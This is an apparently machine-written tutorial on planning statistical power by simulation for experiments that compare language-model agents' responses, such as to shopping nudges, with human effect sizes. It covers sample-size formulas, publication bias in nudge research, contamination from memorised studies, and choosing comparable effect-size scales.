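# Power analysis by simulation for experiments that compare language-model agents with human effect sizes

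## The experiment, the human benchmark and statistical power

Power analysis is the calculation, made before an experiment, of how likely the experiment is to detect an effect of a given size. Psychologists and medical researchers use it to decide how many people to recruit. In recent years researchers have also run behavioural experiments on language-model agents, often to find out whether an agent reacts to a treatment as strongly as people do. An agent here means a language model with its prompt, its settings and any tools. The comparison requires a human benchmark, which is an estimate of the treatment's effect on people and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. In power analysis by simulation, which is one way to plan such a comparison, the researcher writes a program that generates artificial results under stated assumptions, analyses them as planned, and counts how often the analysis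 detects the effect.

### A cue, two products and three questions

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping experiment with about the simplest design of this kind. An agent opens two product pages in an online shop and puts one of the products in its cart. Either neither page has a cue, or one of them has an extra line such as "This product is a best seller!" Each pair of products is an item, and each independent session in which an agent sees one item under one condition is a run. With 50 pairs, ten cues and three conditions (no cue, cue on the first product, cue on the second), the design has 1,500 configurations. The experiment tested seventeen language models, and thirty people made 50 choices each among the same pairs.

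The cue raised people's probability of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points. For the language-model agents, the shift was 0.7 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku, 13.4 with GPT-5 and 37.2 with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all three.

A researcher might use figures like these to learn whether the agent responds to the cue at all, whether its response differs in size from the human response, and whether it matches the human response, meaning that the two effects differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. Claude Sonnet 4 clearly responds, and its effect is 27.3 points larger than the human effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows no clear response. GPT-5 is harder to classify. It responds, and its effect is 3.5 points larger than the human effect, but thirty people are too few to estimate the human effect to within 3.5 points.

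Much of the literature shows only that a response exists and has the right direction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replication efforts in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reproduced between 73% and 81% of published main effects from dozens of psychological experiments. In those replications, models often produced larger effects than people do, and sometimes significant effects where the original study found none. An earlier paper from the shopping team, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), gave agents a basket-choosing game that human participants had already played. Using the same task makes it possible to compare effect sizes, but a study also needs enough data to do so.

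### Hypotheses, errors and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement that the test may reject. If researchers want to know whether an agent responds to the cue at all, the null hypothesis is that the cue shifts its choices by zero points. The alternative hypothesis describes the effect they hope to detect. To plan the experiment, they need to state that effect as a number, such as the 9.9-point shift found in people. Yee and Koh (2026) planned their tests of economic biases in language models this way in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*. For herding, the tendency to follow a crowd over one's own information, their null hypothesis was a rate of 30%, which they took as the rational level, and their alternative was the human benchmark of 70%.

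The false positive rate is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. Researchers usually set it at 5% and call a result statistically significant when the test rejects at that level. If all seventeen agents in the shopping experiment had ignored the cue, seventeen such tests would still have produced 0.85 false positives on average.

Statistical power is the probability that a planned test rejects its null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. The University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Analysis Using Simulation* considers a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, with a fair coin as the null hypothesis and a one-sided test for an excess of heads. Fifty flips give a power of about 0.70, and 93 flips are needed to reach 0.90. The same calculation applies to an agent that picks the cued product in 65% of independent choices.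 Power depends on the assumed alternative as well as the test and the number of flips. Fifty flips of a 55% coin would give much less power, so a study's power is meaningful only for a stated alternative.

Researchers conventionally treat 80% power as adequate, which still leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect. Low power also makes significant results likely to overstate the effect. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, imagine a population in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A sample of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, an exact two-sided test gives a significant result only if at least 18 of them (72%) prefer the same system, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true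 65%.

Power depends on the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated studies. Suppose an agent picks a product about half the time. The standard error of that share is 5 percentage points over 100 independent choices and 2.5 over 400, because quadrupling the data halves the error. An effect is a difference between two shares, each with its own error, so its standard error is about 7 points with 100 choices in each condition.

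The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how uncertain the human benchmark is. Cherep and colleagues report the 9.9 points as significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The estimate is therefore between about 1.96 and 2.58 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is roughly four to five points. GPT-5's effect is 3.5 points larger than the human one, a difference of less than one standard error. The data therefore show neither that GPT-5 is easier to sway than people nor that it is equally easy to sway. In work on how people rate the output of generative models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) argues that researchers should often read inconclusive results as a sign of too little data, not as evidence that two models are equivalent. Claiming that GPT-5 matches people would require an equivalence test.

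### Percentage points and Cohen's d

The effects so far have been raw differences in percentage points. Planning formulas usually use a standardised effect, most often Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. If people choose a product 50% of the time without the cue and 59.9% of the time with it, the raw effect is 9.9 points. A single yes-or-no choice near 50% has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so d is 9.9 / 50, or about 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect.

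Standardising an effect lets researchers compare experiments that used different scales, but it also makes the result depend on how much the responses vary. An agent whose answers vary little can therefore have a larger d than people do for the same raw shift.

### The textbook formula

For two groups of equal size, a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the usual sample-size formula is

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

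With n responses in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. About 80% of estimates fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true effect, so power reaches 80% when the true effect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing the true effect as dσ and solving for n gives n = 2(2.80/d)² ≈ 15.7/d² responses per group.

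For d = 0.2, the required sample is about 393 choices per group, or 786 in all. Sample size is inversely proportional to the square of d, so halving the effect quadruples the sample. The requirement is about 1,570 per group for d = 0.1 and 63 for d = 0.5.

An answer this quick depends on four assumptions, and experiments on agents put pressure on each of them.

The observations must be independent, so that every response adds new information. Repeated runs on one product pair share whatever makes that pair an easy or a hard choice, so they form a cluster, the statistical term for a group of related observations. The human data are also clustered, since thirty people made all 1,500 choices. It is especially tempting to assume independence with language models because their responses cost so little. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026)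 takes an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, measured against a fixed value, and calculates a power of 0.516 with 100 responses and more than 0.999 with 1,000. These figures are correct for independent responses, but a thousand outputs from one model may not be independent.

The two groups must also have the same variance, and the researcher must know it beforehand. Agents' choices can vary far less than people's. In the shopping experiment, viewing a product first raised GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of choosing it by 88.8 percentage points, so its choices hardly vary once the order of the pages is fixed. A standard deviation taken from human participants would be a poor estimate for that agent.

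The estimate must follow a roughly normal distribution, but the individual responses need not. The average of several hundred yes-or-no choices is usually close to normal. The approximation is worse when there are few observations or when an agent picks the same option nearly every time.

Finally, the formula's null hypothesis is an effect of zero, so it only helps test whether the agent responds at all. The 393 choices per condition would be enough to detect an agent effect as large as the human one, but far too few to tell 13.4 points from 9.9. Even if the human effect were known to be exactly 9.9, separating the two would take about 3,200 independent choices per condition. The human estimate also has a standard error, which does not shrink however many times the researcher runs the agent.

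### Replacing the formula with a simulation

Researchers can also estimate power by simulation. They first assume a true effect, for example that the cue shifts the agent's choices by 9.9 points. A program draws an artificial dataset from that assumption, with the planned numbers of items and runs, then applies the planned test and records whether it rejects the null hypothesis. The program repeats this many times with fresh random numbers. The estimated power is the share of repetitions in which the test rejects the null hypothesis.

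In *Power Analysis Through Simulation*, O'Neill explains that simulation is practical because each experimental design needs its own formula, whereas the simulation procedure stays the same for any design whose data a researcher can generate. Simulation can also expose a mismatch between the formula and the analysis. For the 65% coin and fifty flips, the University of Virginia Library got a power of 0.70 from the formula but only about 0.63 from a simulation. The simulation used the standard proportion test in the statistical language R, which by default includes a small correction that the formula leaves out. With the correction switched off, the simulated power rose to 0.72, so the lower figure would have been more useful to a researcher who intended to use the default test.

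Simulation requires explicit assumptions. Simulating a coin takes only one probability, but simulating an agent experiment also requires assumptions about how product pairs differ and how consistently the agent answers. If these assumptions are poor, the estimate of power will be precise but wrong.

### How language research took up power analysis

Psychologists had long used power analysis when Card and colleagues brought it to language research in 2020, with a general simulation procedure and a survey of how underpowered the field's experiments were. They collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, all of which had asked people to rate text on a scale. The most common design used three raters and 100 items. Under typical variation between raters and items, it had adequate power only for differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Automatic tests also lacked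 power. On MRPC, a benchmark of 1,725 items, researchers claimed improvements averaging 0.63 percentage points, but the benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 1.62 points or more.

Later work extended the idea to newer models. *How Many Raters Do You Need?* studied the trade-off between more items and more responses per item when comparing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's agents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It reduces to the textbook formula when the two sets of scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 969 independent questions. *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of medical tests for language models, reported the smallest difference each benchmark could detect with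 80% power, rather than the sample size needed to detect a given difference. These smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.008 to 0.087.

By 2026, official bodies were also giving statistical guidance. NIST, the US standards agency, urges evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, points to power analysis as the way to judge whether a benchmark has enough items. Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026), in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, released a software library for simulating evaluations before running them. Yet only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according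 to Arawjo (2026) in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

Nearly all of this work compares one model with another, so a null hypothesis of zero difference is natural and the comparison needs no human benchmark. Some behavioural studies of agents include a power analysis, but they tend to use a conventional effect size. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) used a small-to-medium effect of 0.3 in the absence of a strong expectation about the true effect. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) assumed standard "large" and "medium" effects even though it tested both people and models. Yee and Koh are unusual in using published human effects as their alternative hypotheses.

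## Choosing a human effect size to plan against

A researcher who plans an agent experiment against a human effect can usually take the benchmark from a single published study, a meta-analysis (a statistical average over many studies), a large replication, or a new group of people who do the agent's task. For the same broad kind of treatment, estimates from these sources can differ by a factor of six. The required sample size depends on the square of the effect, so the planned sample sizes can differ by much more.

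### What each source costs

Getting an effect size from a single published study requires only reading the study, and its original materials are often available. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that reruns published experiments on agents with the original stimuli, conditions and statistical tests. Its 12 studies, chosen from about 100 candidates, had human samples ranging from tens of people to more than 2,100. Estimates from the smallest samples have large sampling errors. With 40 people in each of two groups, Cohen's d has a standard error of about 0.22, so an estimate of 0.4 is compatible with a true effect from about zero to more than 0.8.

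A meta-analysis reduces sampling error by pooling many samples, and if one already exists, it can be used without running a new study. But pooling does not remove a bias that all the studies share, and the average effect may not match the effect of any particular treatment.

Large replications repeat an earlier experiment with many more people, ideally with a promise to publish whatever the result. They are expensive to run, but researchers planning an agent experiment can usually use one that others have already funded, if it exists. Most treatments have never had a large replication, and those that exist may use a task quite different from the agent's.

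With a new human sample, the researcher can give people exactly the materials that the agent sees. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) did this in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, which studied whether Etsy product listings had changed in ways that influence AI agents. The listings had come to contain significantly more information that a model could use, while a human study on the same listings found little or no change for people. The difficulty is recruiting enough people. If each person makes one choice between two products and about half pick each, estimating an effect with a standard error of two percentage points takes 1,250 people per condition, and 5,000 for one point. New samples therefore tend to be small, like the thirty people in the shopping experiment. Their main error is sampling error, which the researcher can at least calculate.

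### How large is the effect of a nudge?

A nudge alters behaviour by changing how choices are presented, without removing options or significantly changing incentives. The best-seller cue in the shopping experiment is an example. Researchers have run hundreds of nudge experiments and argued at length about their average effect, so nudges show how much the choice of benchmark matters.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials in academic journals with trials by two large American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science in government. The average nudge raised take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials, which covered 23 million people. The working-paper version (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) gives the details that a power analysis needs. The journal average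 comes from 74 nudges in 26 trials, with a standard error of 2.5 points and take-up of 26.0% in the control groups. For the 126 government trials, the standard error is 0.3 points and control take-up is 17.2%.

The academic average fell after researchers checked the studies behind it. In *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) read the original papers, starting with the largest effects. The three largest came from one experiment in a Swedish supermarket. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands appeared to raise the organic share of banana sales from 25% to 76%, but the control figure was the previous week's sales, so the experiment had no randomised control group. Another large effect came from comparing schools that had both nudges and a professional chef with schools that had neither. DellaVigna and Linos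 then rechecked the 37 largest effects and dropped the problematic ones, which lowered the average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average d of 0.45, or 0.43 in the corrected version. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data to correct for the tendency of successful results to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when the reanalysis kept only the most precise estimate from each study. "No evidence" in the title does not mean evidence of no effect, because the data fit a zero and a non-zero average about equally well in the first analysis, and in the second the evidence was about three to one for a non-zero average.

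The textbook formula from the previous section converts the values of d into sample sizes. For take-up rates, the equivalent formula uses the variance of a yes-or-no outcome in each group:

n per group = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The table shows the sample sizes needed for 80% power, assuming all observations are independent. For the academic trials, p₁ is 0.260 and p₂ is 0.347, so each group needs about 430 observations.

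| Benchmark | Source | Human effect | Observations per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic trials | DellaVigna and Linos | 8.7 points | 430 |
| Government trials | DellaVigna and Linos | 1.4 points | 11,750 |
| Uncorrected meta-analysis | Mertens and colleagues | d = 0.43 | 85 |
| Corrected, most precise estimates | Maier and colleagues | d = 0.11 | 1,300 |
| Corrected, all estimates | Maier and colleagues | d = 0.04 | 9,800 |

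A study with 85 observations per condition would have only about 11% power if the true effect were 0.11. With an agent, the researcher can often correct this by adding runs, but extra runs do not help if the benchmark is wrong. For example, an agent whose choices shift by 8.7 points matches the academic average but is six times as responsive as people in the government trials.

Both averages also hide large differences between nudges. Frey and Ethayarajh cite a study in which automatic enrolment raised participation in retirement plans from 49% to 86% of new hires, and another in which letters comparing households' electricity use with that of their neighbours reduced consumption by about 2%. In *Meaningless Means #1*, an earlier Data Colada post, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) looked at the extremes among the food studies in the Mertens meta-analysis. In one, a cafeteria served 50% more pasta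 and people ate more of it (d = 3.08). In the other, a menu listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section (d = −0.24). They advise reading the studies closest to the planned treatment and ignoring the average. For an experiment on best-seller labels, a good study of labels in online shops would be a better benchmark than either meta-analysis.

### Why published effects run high

Small samples and selection for significance together inflate published effects. In the academic trials, the median treatment group had 484 people, and the median trial could detect an effect of 6.3 points with 80% power. That implies a standard error of about 2.25 points, so an estimate had to exceed 4.4 points to be significant. Suppose the true effect of a nudge is 1.4 points. About one such trial in ten would give a significant result, and the significant results in the right direction would average about 5.5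 points, roughly four times the true effect. If journals publish mostly those results, published effects will be much too large on average, even if every researcher reports honestly.

The government trials had a median treatment group of 10,006 and could detect an effect of 0.8 points. An effect of 1.4 points would almost always be significant in a trial of that size, so selecting for significant results would do little to distort the estimates. The two units also kept a record of every trial, whatever the result.

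DellaVigna and Linos found direct signs of selection in the journals. Among the most significant results from each paper, over four times as many fell within one standard error above the 1.96 threshold as within one standard error below it. They estimated that a trial with no significant result had only a 10% chance of being written up and published, though that estimate is imprecise. In the 2022 version of their paper, selective publication, made worse by low power, explains about 70% of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 points, and differences between the nudges explain most of the rest.

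Expert judgement does not solve the problem, because experts read the same journals. Forecasters' median prediction for the average effect in the government trials was 4 points. People who ran nudges professionally were much closer, at 1.95 points.

### Planning for a smaller or less certain effect

One remedy is to plan against an estimate corrected for publication bias. Selection models estimate how much less likely insignificant results are to be published, then give more weight to underrepresented results. Other methods check whether less precise studies report larger effects and extrapolate to a study with no sampling error. Maier and colleagues averaged estimates from both approaches, giving more weight to the models that best predicted the data. DellaVigna and Linos used a selection model, which reduced the average effect in academic studies to 3.2 percentage points, with a standard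 error of 1.9. Detecting an effect of that size with control take-up of 26% requires about 3,060 observations per condition.

Corrections for publication bias depend on assumptions that the data cannot fully test. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other methods to the Mertens data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Mertens and colleagues' own adjustments ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on how severe they assumed the bias to be. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the models behind the near-zero averages assume a symmetric distribution of true effects. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, a symmetric model centred near zero implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. A skewed distribution with many small positive effects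 and a few large ones would fit equally well.

The post suggests using the average of the positive true effects instead, which is 0.26 under the model that Maier and colleagues used. That benchmark is risky because it mostly reflects how much nudges vary. If true effects were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive half would still average 0.24. The benchmark suits a researcher who already has good evidence that the particular treatment works on people. The objection to the symmetry assumption is stronger and is a reason to try more than one correction.

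In 2014, Perugini, Gallucci and Costantini proposed safeguard power, which accounts for sampling error by planning against the lower limit of a confidence interval instead of the estimate itself. They suggested a 60% interval, whose lower limit is 0.84 standard errors below the estimate. If the estimate is unbiased, the true effect is larger than this limit about 80% of the time. For the academic nudge trials, the limit is 8.7 − 0.84 × 2.5 = 6.6 points, which is still far above the government figure because the method does not correct for selection. For the corrected estimate, the limit is 3.2 − 0.84 × 1.9 = 1.6 points, which is close to the 1.4 that the government trials found and requires a sample of about 12,000 per condition.

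The lower limit is useful for choosing the number of runs when the question is whether the agent responds at all. The comparison itself should still use the human estimate, because an agent that behaves exactly like people would look oversensitive against a deliberately low benchmark.

The researcher can also let the benchmark vary by drawing the true effect for each simulated dataset from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.2 points and a standard deviation of 1.9. With 3,060 observations per condition, power is 80% if the effect is fixed at 3.2 points, but the chance of detecting a positive effect averaged over the distribution is only about 67%. Raising that average to 80% takes about 7,000 observations per condition. No sample size can raise it above about 95%, because about 5% of the draws are below zero.

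That standard deviation covers uncertainty about the average nudge, but individual nudges also differ from the average. A synthesis of meta-analyses on behaviour change, listed in New Economics Papers (2025), estimated a corrected average of 0.063 and a standard deviation of true effects of 0.129. If those effects were normally distributed, almost a third of treatments would do nothing or backfire. A researcher who knows only that the treatment is "a nudge" should draw simulated effects from a distribution about that wide. A researcher with a good study of the same treatment can use a narrower distribution. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman suggests using language models to write such simulations, with different assumptions about the size and variability of the effect.

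### When people and agents did different experiments

Even an accurate human estimate may come from an experiment that differs from the one planned for agents. The academic nudges involved more face-to-face contact than the government ones, which mostly arrived by letter or email, and the 2020 analysis found that the medium helped to explain the gap in effects. An agent reads text, so comparing it with a benchmark from a face-to-face treatment mixes the difference between agents and humans with a difference in medium.

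Incentives and setting also matter. In the vegetarian-menu study, 750 people recruited online imagined meeting a friend at a restaurant and picked a dish. In the pasta study, cafeteria customers bought a real lunch. An agent choosing from a written menu is much closer to the imagined dinner, because it doesn't pay or get hungry. If only the pasta result were available, a gap between the agent and people could arise because the agent wasn't buying a real lunch, as easily as from a difference in how they respond to the menu.

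Some human effects depend on the population in a way that repeated runs of one model cannot reproduce. One example is the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked agents to state a preference and guess how many others shared it, then compared the guesses with the actual share among repeated samples from the same model. Those samples agreed with one another far more than people do, so the agents appeared to underestimate consensus by 3.8 to 18.5 points. Bose treats the result as an artefact and recommends comparing the guesses with an outside population.

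Original materials remove some of these differences, but the researcher still has to decide how to set up the agent. Liu and colleagues tested ten models with four agent designs and found that the design strongly affected how well agents matched people, but that more detailed designs did not steadily improve the match. The researcher therefore needs to set the benchmark before anyone tunes the prompt, because otherwise they can keep adjusting the agent until it matches.

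### When the model has read the study

Language models train on text that describes famous experiments and their results, so an agent may reproduce a human effect because the published finding was in its training data. This problem is known as contamination. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies comparing language models with people, only one of which had tested the models on new scenarios.

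Bose built the benchmark PsyAgentBench to separate the possible explanations. Each experiment runs with its name in the prompt ("named") or as a routine task ("blind"), and with either the textbook materials or invented materials of the same structure. A third factor gives the agent an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none. Each combination has 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items, and the released data contain 41,904 trials. Bose fixed a human baseline for each effect in advance, taking it from the original study or the strongest available meta-analysis.

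The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without a persona.

| Effect | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring (index) | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing (points) | 50 | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 |
| Sunk cost (points) | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

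In the conformity test, based on Solomon Asch's experiments, scripted peers all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the agent answers. The agent never went along with them unless the prompt named the experiment. Anchoring is the influence of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, with an index of 0 if the agent ignores the number and 1 if it repeats it. Naming the experiment made little difference to anchoring. The agent ignored the number when it knew the answer and repeated it when the question was about an invented quantity, which is arguably sensible when the prompt contains no other information. Framing, a shift in preference for a safe option when the wording changes from losses to gains, appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. The sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, never appeared.

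With invented materials and a named prompt, the agent conformed 39.2% of the time (95% interval 30.9% to 48.1%), compared with a human baseline of 37%. A researcher who had run only that version would have reported a close match with people, but the same model conformed 0% or 83.3% of the time in other versions.

In a fifth test, agents had to divide points between their own group and another. The model refused in up to 23.8% of trials without a persona, but in no more than 4.4% with either persona. Any measure of favouritism uses only the remaining trials, so these unequal refusal rates make the comparison between conditions unfair.

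The clearest sign of memorisation came from a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. With an agreeable persona and a named prompt, it conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of trials with invented materials. For gpt-oss-120B, familiar materials alone did not produce conformity or a framing effect in the blind textbook trials, which is some reassurance. Naming the experiment may also act as an instruction to conform, and Bose has not yet tested this by putting the wrong name in the prompt. Four of the five effects were tested on only one model, and the invented materials were harder than the originals for the Llama models.

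A sensible precaution in a new experiment is to leave the study's name out of the prompt and include reworded or invented items alongside the originals. If the effect disappears on the new items, the match with the human benchmark is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to the treatment elsewhere. Hullman and colleagues discuss stricter options, such as using a model with public training data or scenarios written after the model's training cutoff. A researcher can also define a complete set of scenarios, such as every combination of prices and labels, and test a random sample of them. The results then generalise to that set even if the model has memorised some of it.

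### Human results as a noisy standard

Hullman and colleagues also question treating a published human result as the truth. Many well-known findings in behavioural science have failed to replicate, and many of the original studies had low power. A single result is therefore a noisy estimate of how people behave, yet few of the validation studies they examined discussed this. An agent that fails to reproduce a published effect may match real human behaviour better than the original study did.

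Two exceptions are teams that recruited 1,000 and 2,058 people, had them complete a set of earlier studies, and compared the agents with what those people did. Some of the original effects did not replicate in the new human samples, so it would have been wrong to fault the agents for not reproducing them.

Liu and colleagues build the uncertainty into their scoring. They convert the human data into a probability π_h that the effect exists in people, and the agent's data into a matching probability π_a. The agreement score, in its simplest form, is

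π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

When the human evidence is strong, π_h is close to 1 and the score depends almost entirely on the agent. Evenly balanced evidence gives a π_h of 0.5 and a score of 0.5 whatever the agent does, so matching noise does not affect the score. A second score compares the sizes of the effects.

Using only effects that have replicated well would reduce the noise, and Liu and colleagues chose their 12 studies partly on that basis. But classic, well-replicated experiments are also the most likely to have appeared in a model's training data. A new human sample tested on newly written items avoids both problems. This is a strong reason to pay for one when the aim is to compare the agent with people. Researchers can then use published estimates to help decide how many people to recruit.

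## Putting agent and human effects on one scale

Comparing an agent's effect with a human benchmark requires a common unit. Cohen's d can be misleading here, even though published studies report it for all kinds of outcomes, because it depends on how much responses vary, and agents' responses often vary much less than people's.

Suppose a treatment raises the average answer on a seven-point rating scale by 0.3 points, for people and for an agent alike. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for people's ratings and 0.4 for the agent's, d is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.20 for people and 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 for the agent. Detecting the human effect with 80% power takes about 393 people per group, and detecting the agent's takes about 29 independent runs per group. These sample sizes are correct for testing whether people and the agent each respond at all. But comparing the two values of d would suggest that the agent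 is almost four times as responsive, even though the shifts are identical. Comparing d can also hide a real difference. If the agent's d were 0.20 with the same standard deviation of 0.4, it would appear to match people, but its ratings would have shifted by only 0.08 points, about a quarter of the human shift.

### Why agents' answers vary less

People's answers vary because people differ from one another and because each person is somewhat inconsistent. Repeated runs of one prompt vary only because the model picks its words partly at random. Researchers can restore some of the missing variation by giving each run a description of a different person, called a persona.

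Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured how much variation personas restore. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, gave them surveys, economic games and five published experiments, then had a language model answer as each person. The first analysis used GPT-4o, and the November 2026 version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With the interview transcript in the prompt, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.84 times the human one on the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), 0.79 times on personality questions and 0.43 times in the economic games. With only demographic details in the prompt, the ratios fell to 0.70, 0.42 and 0.26. The ratio in the rating example, 0.4 / 1.5 = 0.27, is therefore low but realistic.

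Any good predictor would produce some of this compression, because a model that gives each person's most likely answer leaves out the unpredictable part of what people say. When Park and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on people's other survey answers, its predictions had 0.85 times the human spread, about the same as the interview simulations. The simulations were also more consistent than people, giving the same answer to 96% of the survey questions when run twice, whereas people repeated 80% of their answers after two weeks.

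*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes another cause of reduced variance, which is that training that makes models agreeable can push their answers towards whatever is socially desirable. The size of the reduction also differs between models. With demographic prompts, the spread of GPT-4o's survey answers was 0.94 times the human spread, compared with 0.70 times for Opus 5.5. A researcher should therefore measure the agent's spread in a pilot that uses the planned model and prompt.

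### Three common scales

The simplest remedy is to compare the effects in raw units. In the rating example, both effects are 0.3 points, whatever the spread. This comparison is fair when people and agents do the same task on the same response scale. It can mislead when one group's average is too close to the end of the scale, since an agent whose average rating is already 6.8 out of 7 cannot go up by 0.3.

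Comparing effects in raw units also requires that the agent use the scale as people do. Lin argues that changing the respondent can change what a score means, and cites an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Before comparing an agent's shift with the human one, a researcher should check that it persists under a few rewordings that preserve the meaning.

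Another option is to divide both effects by the human standard deviation. In the example, this gives 0.20 for people and 0.20 for the agent. Dividing by the same number preserves the ratio between the two raw shifts, and the researcher can set a margin in the units of the published literature, such as 0.2 human standard deviations, or 0.3 points. The comparison is fair when both outcomes use the same scale and the standard deviation comes from the benchmark's population.

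The standard deviation must also describe the same kind of response as the effect. One of the five experiments in the Park study averages three ratings from each person. If the ratings correlate at 0.4, their average has a standard deviation 77% as large as that of a single rating, so the same raw shift gives a d about 1.3 times as large. A researcher who divided an agent's effect on single ratings by the standard deviation of the averages would overstate the agent's d by that factor.

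The power calculation should still use the agent's own standard deviation, because it determines how precisely a given number of runs measures the agent's shift. The human standard deviation only sets the units for comparing the two effects.

For yes-or-no choices, the odds ratio is a third option. The odds of a choice are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds with the treatment divided by the odds without it. A cue that raises people's probability of choosing a product from 50% to 59.9% changes the odds from 1 to 1.49, an odds ratio of 1.49. If an agent already chooses the product 90% of the time, the same odds ratio raises its probability to only 93.1%. In percentage points, the agent looks about a third as responsive as people. The two responses are equal on the odds-ratio scale, which is fair if the cue shifts weak and strong preferences by the same amount. Percentage points are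 the better scale if the researcher wants to know how many purchases the cue changes.

Pooling different items before calculating an odds ratio can understate an effect. Suppose an agent chooses one product 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, and a cue multiplies the odds of choosing each by four. The probabilities rise to 30.8% and 97.3%, and their average rises from 50% to 64%. The odds ratio calculated from those averages is only 1.78. Agents with strong preferences about particular items can therefore look less responsive than they are, so researchers should estimate the odds ratio within each item and then average the log odds ratios.

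Cohen's d is a poor choice for yes-or-no outcomes near 0% or 100%, where the standard deviation is close to zero. In one experiment on trust, all 513 of Park and colleagues' demographic simulations chose the target option in one condition and only 1 of 539 did in the other. The resulting d was 32.4, compared with 0.33 for people.

### Paired and between-person effects

A second mismatch comes from the design. Human experiments often assign each person to one condition, because someone who sees both versions of a question may guess what the experiment is about. An agent that starts each session without memory can answer every item in both conditions. The natural analysis for the agent is then paired, using the difference between conditions for each item.

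The paired effect size, d_z, divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. If responses have a standard deviation of σ in each condition and correlate at ρ across conditions, the variance of a difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ). It follows that

d_z = d / √(2(1 − ρ))

d_z equals d when ρ = 0.5, but when ρ = 0.9, a d of 0.2 becomes a d_z of 0.2 / √0.2 = 0.45. The correlation can be this high for an agent because an item that gets a high rating in one condition usually gets a high rating in the other.

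By the textbook formula, a paired test with 80% power needs (2.80 / d_z)² pairs, or about 40 when d_z is 0.45. The between-person version of the same effect needs 393 responses in each group. The paired test needs fewer responses because it removes differences between items, so the smaller sample is not evidence that the agent is more responsive.

The two mismatches multiply. In the rating example, the agent's d was 0.75 when standardized by its own spread, and with ρ = 0.9 its d_z would be 1.68. That is more than eight times the human d of 0.20, although both describe the same 0.3-point shift.

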